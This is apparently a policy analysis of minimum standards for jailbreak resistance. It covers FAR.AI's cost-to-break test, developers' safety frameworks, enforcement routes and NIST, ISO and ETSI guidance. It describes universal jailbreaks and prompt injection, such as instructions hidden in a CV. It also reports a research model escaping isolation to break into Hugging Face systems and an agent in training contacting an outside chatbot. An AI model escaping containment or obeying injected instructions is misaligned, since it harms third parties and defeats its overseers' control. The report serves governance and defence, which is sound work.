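The order of the models stays the same whichever method FAR.AI uses and when the method's other settings change, but the size of the gaps depends on the method. FAR.AI's headline is that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold, but this compares a simple average, $58, with a lower bound for the two strongest models that comes from a different calculation. When the attacker screens first, the bound is between 69 and 139 times Grok 4.5's cost, depending on the domain, and between 24 and 46 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When the attacker tests everything in full, the bound is little more than twice Gemini's cost for cyberattacks. The true gaps could be much larger, since nobody knows how far above the bound the two strongest models' costs are.

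A model's weakest domain depends on the attacker's method. The launch post lists cyber as Grok 4.5's cheapest domain to break, at $24. But in the estimate for an attacker who screens first, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks. A rule that a model must cost at least $10,000 to break would therefore have to specify the attacker's method.

All these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They include the price of using the model, but not the attacker's time or the risk that the developer closes the account. Gleave considers account bans a weak defence at present because people can buy access through resellers.

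### What a pass leaves out

FAR.AI used only static attacks, whose wording is fixed before the model replies. It left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, because they are too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, but FAR.AI found none when it tested the model around the end of June. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards in between, but the difference in testing methods could explain the results just as well. If it does, a model can meet the minimum and still be jailbroken by experts in less than a day.

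FAR.AI's other work supports this. According to an AI Frontiers profile of its chief executive, Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's red team has found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

The test also covers only short exchanges, with one message and sometimes a scripted follow-up, but a harmful project might take much longer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies uses the term "universal jailbreak" only for techniques that support harmful processes needing many interactions with a model. His team worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and with Anthropic on its classifiers, and found attacks on both companies' systems.

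FAR.AI checks that a harmful answer is detailed and relevant, but not that it is correct. If jailbreaks make a model less capable, some of the answers FAR.AI counted as successes may be wrong and of little use to an attacker. Gleave cites one study in which jailbreaking cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, but also newer research from Anthropic in which the loss almost disappears in the latest models. He advises against relying on this loss of accuracy for safety.

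All 360 requests are harmful, so the standard doesn't penalize a developer for refusing harmless ones. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 a harmless question about how sake is fermented, Anthropic's safeguards treated it as a biology question and passed it to a less capable model.

The largest omission from version 1.0 may be open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. FAR.AI left them out while it worked out a fair standard for them. It tests every frontier open-weight release and, according to Gleave, has never needed more than a few hours to break one. But FAR.AI's main argument for a shared minimum is that an attacker who fails with one model will try another. An attacker who fails with the models from the four companies on the leaderboard could download an open-weight model.

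OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since July. Gray Swan has scored GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, but its scores are success rates per attempt. These do not show whether a reusable jailbreak exists, so they are not enough to determine whether either model would meet FAR.AI's standard.

### How developers responded

Rohin Shah, who directs advanced AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, replied that jailbreaks vary in severity and that the results do not fully assess Gemini's safety. SpaceXAI did not answer a request for comment. Anthropic, whose models did well, credited its sustained investment in safeguards.

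Shah has a point, since FAR.AI counts every universal jailbreak equally. Developers also disagree about how severe a jailbreak is. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave says that FAR.AI reported what it considered a serious universal jailbreak to one company, which said that fixing it was not on its roadmap. Another company treated the same kind of output as its highest priority.

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a shared severity rating for jailbreaks, based on the scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported in November that the rating would measure how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Such a rating could address Shah's objection, but someone would still have to decide which grades are unacceptable.

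FAR.AI is also not fully independent, because it tests unreleased models for developers including OpenAI, whose model was one of the two that passed. It also tests released models for governments, including the EU's AI Office. These ties are a reason for someone else to repeat the test, though bias seems unlikely to explain a result of 448 universal jailbreaks against none.

FAR.AI did not need any company's permission, because it used the same paid access as other customers. The standard therefore has some outside verification, and the test procedure makes its requirement fairly definite. No law requires companies to meet the standard or penalizes them for failing. A company that fails gets bad publicity and may lose customers, but it can keep selling the model unchanged. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

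### Proposals without a pass mark

GovAI concentrates on biological misuse and on what developers should disclose. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and include how often the safeguards block harmless requests.
2. Report robustness in a standard way, including how easily someone can get past the safeguards and how capable the model is afterwards.
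3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model.
4. State how the safeguards will become stricter as the model becomes more useful for biological harm.
5. Report how the developer reassesses and updates its safeguards after new findings.
6. Give vetted researchers access to abilities that other users cannot have.
7. Add further oversight wherever the developer relaxes restrictions for those researchers.

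Several of these would fill gaps in FAR.AI's test. The first would show whether a developer got a good score by making its model refuse too much, and the second would show whether a jailbroken model still gives competent answers. The third matters because companies often sell one model in several forms with different safeguards. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning settings, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so both models may be less resistant at lower settings than they were in the test.

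However, a developer could follow all seven recommendations and still report that its safeguards are poor. GovAI sketches a way to combine the results into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker, much as RAND's scale does for the theft of model weights. These levels could become a minimum standard if someone decided which level a given model needs. GovAI calls the framework preliminary, and it covers only the domain in which FAR.AI found the strongest defences, so chemical weapons, explosives and cyberattacks would need separate levels.

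The UK AI Security Institute's approach is older and more general. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which predates the institute's change of name in February 2025, sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes those safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute also supplies a template of questions for developers to work through.

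Any minimum level of resistance would be set in the first step, and the developer chooses it. The institute suggests turning existing policies into requirements. For example, a policy that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model would become a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. No developer could meet this requirement literally. The institute recommends naming the attackers the developer has in mind, which makes the requirement more realistic, but the institute doesn't say how many hours or attempts the safeguards should withstand.

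The fifth step also lets the developer decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. A company could therefore complete all five steps and still release a model that FAR.AI could break for $58. The institute encourages developers to use outside testers, show their reasoning to third parties and publish a version of it with sensitive details removed. Outsiders could then challenge the company's conclusion, but the company would not have to change it.

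## What do developers promise in their own safety frameworks?

The largest AI developers already set their own requirements in company policies called frontier safety frameworks. These are essentially promises to add safeguards if a model crosses a capability threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (April 2025), sets two thresholds, High and Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, quotes the definitions. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making a biological threat once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI promises to have safeguards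 in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

Developers test for thresholds like these partly through "uplift trials", which compare how well novices do with and without a model's help. The results aren't always clear. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. When a test result is unclear, the developer also decides whether its promise applies.

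### From the Seoul summit to 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish their own frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Four more companies signed later. The commitments are voluntary, and by December 2025 METR had found only twelve published frameworks.

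By METR's count, all twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models and explain how the company may update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The counts don't measure how demanding these provisions are.

Companies have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, after the Hugging Face breach.

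### How robust do the safeguards have to be?

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework with the wording METR recorded in December 2025 for three other companies.

| Company | Wording | Kind of bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Qualitative, by comparison with an older system |
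| OpenAI | Risks "sufficiently minimized" before release | Company judgement |
| Google DeepMind | Thresholds mark where a model without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | Company judgement |
| Meta | Development stops if a critical risk "cannot be mitigated" | Company judgement |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | "Quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize" | Number, with discretion |

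Google DeepMind's and Meta's wording helps to determine when a model needs safeguards, but not how much attack the safeguards must withstand.

Anthropic's standard is closer to one an outsider could check. A tester with access to both sets of filters could run the same attacks on each and compare the results. But the policy doesn't specify the attacks, and Anthropic had already built a stronger generation of classifiers by the time version 3.4 took effect. Attackers also improve, so filters that only matched the original ones would offer less protection every year. Anthropic expects to keep its models hard to jailbreak, but writes that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

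xAI did give a number. In its August 2025 framework, it set a limit for release of fewer than 1 answer in 20 on what it called restricted queries. A limit like this means little until the company also fixes the requests and the attacks. Grok 4.5 would have met it on FAR.AI's plainly worded requests, even though most of the expert's jailbreak combinations were universal against the same model.

### SaferAI's assessment

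In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a score, their reasoning and suggested improvements for each company on each criterion.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%.

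| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

In the last row, SaferAI checks whether a company commits to raising its safeguards to a set level of measured effectiveness once a measure of danger reaches a set threshold. A pass mark for jailbreak resistance would belong here. For instance, a company might promise that if a model helps novices complete a certain share of weapon-making tasks, the company will not release it until a skilled red team has failed to find a universal jailbreak in a certain number of hours. Even the best parts of all twelve frameworks combined score only 28% on this row. The thresholds should follow from a stated limit on how much risk the company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on stating such a limit,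 and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them.

Most companies also scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. Many used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over important decisions, such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented a role resembling an executive responsible for risk.

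These grades apply to documents, so a careful company with a thin framework would score poorly. Stelling and colleagues checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its 34% score does not apply to version 3.4.

### What OpenAI discloses about its practice

A company's practice can be more detailed than its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company handles a model from training to release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives the details.

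OpenAI divides a model's development and deployment into three stages, which are research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. After release, it relies more on the model's training, on classifiers and on investigations of suspicious users. Before releasing a frontier model, OpenAI rechecks robustness with an in-house system that runs automated attacks, and it publishes its safety results in a document called a system card. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

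The most precise figures concern OpenAI's control over its own models. In July 2026 a research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, and it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It has also disclosed that on 20 September an agent in training used a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

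An outsider could hold OpenAI to the 35-second figure. For jailbreaks, however, OpenAI describes a process that covers who attacks the model, what the company publishes and who reviews the release decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review that decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI therefore still judges for itself whether the safeguards are robust enough for release.

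### Who judges compliance, and who can change the rules?

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release a model. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it made the right decisions.

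In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its first framework and published four shortcomings, one of which was that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing would make the tests worse. The delay was trivial and the reason is plausible, but the case shows that a developer can miss a deadline in its own framework and then extend it.

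A much larger revision, Version 3.0, came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version also promised a pause if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced the unconditional commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and a more demanding list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list unilaterally.

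Anthropic's reason is that risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that all its close competitors are containing the risk better than it is. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met.

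The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. This objection holds even if Anthropic's reasoning is correct, because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause for the case where it matters most, when competitors are not pausing.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Once a developer crosses it, Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations call for models that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic therefore now recommends this level of robustness for companies in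 its own position, but it has not guaranteed that its own models will meet it.

Anthropic's plan at that threshold includes better red teaming. The company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, based on a comparison, graded by Anthropic itself, between an automated system and the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers.

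Outside reviewers can make it harder for developers to assess themselves leniently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the securities filing, agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and kept the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. The review covered automated research, not jailbreaks, but the same arrangement could work for safeguards.

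OpenAI's planned rewrite raises a similar timing problem. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI responded with some costly precautions, including a two-week halt to part of the training of its newest model. It also decided to revise the document that defines the threshold, so the company could make its own rules stricter or looser just as one of its models might reach that threshold.

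### The case for letting companies write the rules

Companies can correct a bad rule quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, faster than almost any legislature could amend a statute. Companies also know where measurement fails. Anthropic's first framework required a sixfold margin between the models it tested and a danger threshold. The company dropped this requirement in 2024 because its tests could not measure such a margin with confidence. If a statute had required the same margin, every developer might have had to keep reporting a figure that meant very little.

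Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition also spreads good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. GovAI points out that company frameworks have also given lawmakers something to build on. Yet Amodei calls in the same essay for legislation on risk assessments and outside testing, so even a prominent advocate of company-led practice does not think it is enough.

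A company may also do more than it has promised. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up. The pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can decide when it ends.

Flexibility is easier to defend when outsiders can see how a company uses it. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification. They also found that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell learning from backsliding. Anthropic publishes a change log and marked-up versions of its framework, which is partly why its retreat is easy to document.

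### Can anyone take a company to court over a broken promise?

A framework by itself fails most of the four-part test. It rarely contains a definite requirement, outside checks are partial and usually need the company's cooperation, and the main penalty for breaking it is bad publicity. California and the EU now attach legal duties to frameworks, but the document a company uses to meet those duties may not be its best-known framework. OpenAI has a separate text for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents.

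General laws against false statements offer another way to enforce these promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated breaking a privacy policy as deception. State attorneys general have similar powers, and many state laws let consumers sue. A company that advertised a jailbreak filter it had secretly switched off would be an obvious target for such a case.

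The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices covers some broken promises more directly. Under the directive, a company can mislead consumers by breaching a code of conduct it has told them it is bound by, if the commitment is firm and verifiable rather than aspirational. If a company's safety framework counts as a code of conduct, a promise of filters "at least as robust" as an earlier system might be firm and verifiable enough, but a promise to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk probably would not be.

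US law also lets investors sue over materially false statements in a prospectus, and Anthropic's statement about its research threshold appeared in an amendment to one. Business customers can write a level of robustness into their contracts, which would give them a claim even if the developer had not misled anyone. The other routes all require a misleading statement, so they offer little recourse against a developer that openly promises very little or changes its framework before departing from it.

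## What do the formal standards bodies specify?

Under a company framework, the developer writes the requirements and judges whether it has met them. A technical standard has outside authors, so it could set a stricter test. By early December 2026, the US agency NIST, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European standards body ETSI had all published guidance on attacks against AI systems, but none had set a level of resistance that a model must reach.

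### How standards bodies make a standard, and when it binds

ISO writes its information-technology standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Experts in a working group draft the text, and national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, comment and vote on successive versions.

ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI, took four years to get through this process. The starting year comes from the guide *ISO/IEC 27090* by IsecT, a company that runs a reference site on ISO's security standards. The later dates come from four catalogue entries: Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090*, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025) and *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), and *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026) from ISS, Serbia's standards institute.

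| Stage | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Working group starts | 2022 |
| Voting closes on the committee draft | 21 March 2024 |
| Draft goes out for public comment | April to July 2025 |
| Final draft | June 2026 |
| Publication | 14 October 2026 |

The working group started in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The leading developers had replaced their models many times by the time the group finished.

A finished standard is voluntary until a law or a contract makes it binding. Governments and private customers can make following it a condition of purchase. For example, a bank might buy a customer-service chatbot under a contract that requires the supplier to follow ETSI's AI security standard. If the supplier skipped the security testing in that standard, the bank could sue for breach of contract even though no law mentions the standard.

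A contract like this makes a standard binding but not more precise. If the standard gives no figure for how many attacks may succeed, the bank has to negotiate one itself.

### Process standards and performance standards

A performance standard sets a level that a product must reach, such as a rule that a fire door must hold back a fire for 30 minutes in a test furnace. A process standard sets a procedure that an organisation must follow, such as a rule that the building's owner must inspect the door every six months and keep a record. An owner could follow the inspection rule and still have a door that burns through in ten minutes.

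Nearly everything that NIST, ISO and ETSI have published on AI security is either general guidance or a process standard, which sets out steps for a developer to follow. A developer can meet a process standard even if its model is easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI's proposed minimum for jailbreak resistance is a performance standard, because a model fails if certain attacks work on it.

### NIST

NIST's best-known AI document, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), is a voluntary, general guide to managing risk in any kind of AI system. It groups the work under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. A July 2024 supplement, the Generative AI Profile, is more specific about attacks. Its suggested actions include red teaming a system to see how well it resists prompt injection. An organisation would have carried out this suggestion even if the results were terrible.

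NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the framework's online edition, the White House instructed NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these changes concerns resistance to attack.

A second document, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides a shared vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge of the system. For generative AI, the classification includes direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse, and attacks on agents. According to a summary by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the taxonomy also pairs each kind of attack with defences and their limitations.

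In slides on the 2025 edition of the taxonomy, Vassilev suggests that its new index of attacks and defences will help companies build products that check compliance. But the taxonomy contains no requirements for developers to comply with. It would be useful to anyone writing a performance standard, which would have to name the attacks a model must withstand in terms that different assessors understand the same way.

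AI 800-1 deals most directly with jailbreaks. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) concerns people who deliberately use a model to cause harm, for instance by getting help with a weapon or a cyberattack. It sets out seven objectives for developers:

1. Identify potential misuse.
2. Plan how to manage the risk.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
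4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Reduce the risk before deployment.
6. Monitor misuse and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the company manages the risk.

NIST sets no pass mark for jailbreak resistance, which would fall under the fifth objective, and lets developers meet all seven objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate". It acknowledges in a footnote that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science. The document also covers only the additional risk that a model creates. A jailbreak that produced a page from a chemistry textbook would therefore matter less than one that produced help unavailable elsewhere, so a count of successful jailbreaks would not measure the risk NIST is concerned about.

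NIST explains why it goes no further. It describes safeguards as "often brittle", since a model that has learned to refuse a harmful request will often comply if the attacker rewords it. Few techniques existed for judging whether safeguards were adequate in real conditions. Testers also struggle to imitate real attackers, who may have more time or rarer expertise. Some realistic tests, such as trying to make a volatile substance, would be dangerous.

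These were good reasons in January 2025, when NIST issued the second public draft of AI 800-1. They are somewhat weaker now that FAR.AI, Gray Swan and others have tested named frontier models with large sets of attacks, although those tests still don't measure real-world harm. NIST was still calling the document a draft in October 2026.

### NIST's unfinished security controls

NIST's fourth project, an AI overlay for SP 800-53, could eventually have more force than the others. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, such as rules on who may access a system and what records to keep. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. US federal agencies already have to apply the catalogue to their own information systems, so an AI overlay could affect developers that sell to the government even if it remained voluntary for everyone else.

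NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes five planned uses, covering assistants built on language models, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems. The project had "AI" in its name until 20 October 2026, when NIST changed it because an executive order of 29 September had directed federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

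The new name covers much more than NIST has published. By 20 October, NIST had released only a concept paper and an annotated outline of one overlay. NIST (2026) prepared the outline for a workshop in January. It covers predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, such as fraud detectors, but not language models. The overlay for developers depends partly on AI 800-1. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) proposes to link the catalogue's controls to that draft, "resources pending".

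The overlays' purpose may also limit what they do about jailbreaks. NIST wants them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. A hidden instruction that makes an email assistant forward private messages threatens confidentiality, but a user who jailbreaks a chatbot to learn how to make a nerve agent may not threaten the system's information, since the people at risk are outside the system.

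### ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it covers how a company organises its work. It calls for policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. According to the online guide *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard's annex contains 38 controls on subjects such as data governance, bias and suppliers. The standard contains no technical security controls, which it leaves to ISO 27001, the general standard for information security.

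Unlike NIST's documents, ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company hire an accredited body to audit it and certify that it complies. A 2025 companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the auditors. A company with no system for managing AI risks would fail the audit. But the auditor does not have to attack the company's model, so a customer can't tell from the certificate how many jailbreaks work.

ISO/IEC 27090, the standard that took four years, covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page of advice on what the attack is, what damage it could do, and how to detect and mitigate it. The standard sets no requirements, so a model cannot fail it. ISO's abstract describes the published text as guidance, although the word was dropped from the title between the 2025 and 2026 drafts.

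IsecT also points out that the standard addresses threats that worry the owner of an AI system and largely leaves out threats to other people, such as hackers who use a chatbot to learn new techniques. The standard therefore clearly covers a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV to fool a recruiter's AI system. It mostly doesn't cover a user who jailbreaks a model to get help with a weapon, which is the case that frontier developers' safety frameworks concentrate on.

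### ETSI's standard and its British origin

ETSI's standard goes further because it contains requirements. It began as a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security from DSIT, the British government's technology department. After a public consultation, DSIT updated the code in January 2025, added an implementation guide and announced plans to turn the code into a global standard. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* also traces the text to earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies.

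ETSI published the first version of its baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification in April 2025. It contained 13 principles and 72 more detailed items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. National standards organisations then voted to approve a revised text as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

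That deadline applied to standards bodies, not to AI developers. A European Standard isn't automatically a harmonised one, and a company that follows EN 304 223 is not presumed to comply with EU law. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), lists the standard in its catalogue with "None" under directives or regulations.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) applies to everything from small neural networks to frontier models. It defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs so that it produces errors or unintended outcomes. That definition covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections, although the word "jailbreak" does not appear in the document and "indirect prompt injection" appears only in the introduction, as an example of a risk.

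### What an assessor would check

Provision 5.1.2-2 is the closest ETSI comes to a performance requirement. It requires developers and system operators (the businesses that put a model to use) to ensure that AI systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". Every language model would fail this requirement if "withstand" meant that no attack ever succeeds.

An assessor would have to find a more workable interpretation. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers assessing conformance, and other provisions in the standard suggest what evidence to ask for. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

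| Evidence an assessor could ask for | Provision | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An analysis of the threats to the system | 5.1.3-1 | Required |
| Controls on attacks through the interface that customers' software uses, such as a limit on how fast they can send requests | 5.2.2-2 | Required |
| Records showing that the developer tested the released model as part of a security assessment | 5.2.5-1 | Required |
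| Testing by independent specialists | 5.2.5-2.1 | Recommended |
| A new round of tests after a major update | 5.4.1-2 | Recommended |

Suppose a developer has all of this evidence, and its test report shows that most of an expert's jailbreaks worked. One assessor might conclude that the model did not withstand attack. Another might decide that the developer did all that anyone can expect when no defence is perfect, because it designed the system with attacks in mind, tested it and recorded the results. The second assessor could cite the warning in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies. Two competent assessors could disagree, so the provision they are assessing is not definite enough to pass the first part of the four-part test.

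The testing requirement, 5.2.5-1, is much clearer but less strict. A developer that released a model without any security testing would fail, and two assessors would probably agree. A developer that tested the model, found it easy to jailbreak and released it anyway would still meet the requirement.

Several other provisions are specific enough to tell whether a developer has failed to meet them. For example, a developer must publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, and anyone can check whether it has done so.

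ETSI's standard mentions prompt injection only once, but two of its requirements help address it. If a developer finds a threat it can't resolve, it must tell the system operators, who must tell their users. Prompt injection is probably such a threat if David C is right that nobody will ever completely fix it. The standard also requires companies to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which is close to David C's advice. For example, a recruiter's AI system could score CVs without having permission to send interview invitations. An instruction hidden in a CV might still distort its score, but it couldn't make the system send an invitation.

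The standard could also spread through contracts. A company that works with an outside provider must investigate that provider, and should ensure that it follows the standard too. If large customers followed this recommendation, their contracts could require AI developers to follow EN 304 223 without any new law, though developers would still not have to reach any particular level of jailbreak resistance.

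### Catalogues of threats

Testers often use two public catalogues to decide which attacks to try. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection first and treats jailbreaking as a form of it. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a database of techniques attackers use against AI systems.

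ETSI cites another OWASP guide, the AI Exchange, for ten of the thirteen principles in its standard, and ATLAS's list of mitigations for five. But it classes these references as informative, so a company can conform to the standard without using either one. The catalogues help testers remember to check for known kinds of attack, but they don't set a limit on how often an attack may succeed.

### Why nearly all of these are process standards

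The most important explanation is probably NIST's, that the methods for testing safeguards are immature. A standards body can't easily set a maximum attack success rate while testers still measure that rate in different ways.

The standards' breadth is another obstacle to setting specific limits. ISO's committee draft of 27090 was meant for organisations of every type and size, and ETSI's standard covers spam filters as well as frontier models. Developers of both can sensibly be told to test their systems before release, but a limit on how many weapons-related jailbreaks may succeed would make no sense for a spam filter.

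If ISO's working group had chosen a list of attacks and a pass mark in 2022, both would have been badly out of date by publication in 2026. Process standards stay current much longer because they require companies to analyse current threats and test against them. They can also lead a careless company to do testing it would otherwise have skipped.

Voting may have the same effect. A draft standard needs broad support from national bodies, and they can more easily agree that developers should test their models than agree on a result that some of those models would fail.

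These obstacles apply less to a narrow standard for frontier models. Such a standard could specify the test method and leave a regulator or customer to set and update the pass mark. The fire-door rule works because laboratories agree on how to run the furnace, so "30 minutes" means the same thing in every laboratory. There is no agreed test method for jailbreaks yet.

### The UK institute's plan for best practice

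The UK government's AI Security Institute has begun work that could lead to more specific standards. In a speech on 22 September 2026, the prime minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. The institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October. It plans to work with developers and others on the technical practices it considers most urgent, and expects that the results could later inform formal standards.

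The institute is well placed to help with the measurement problem because it has tested frontier models for three years and found universal jailbreaks in some of them. But its plan emphasizes risks that arise during model development, so jailbreaks of released models may not be its top priority.

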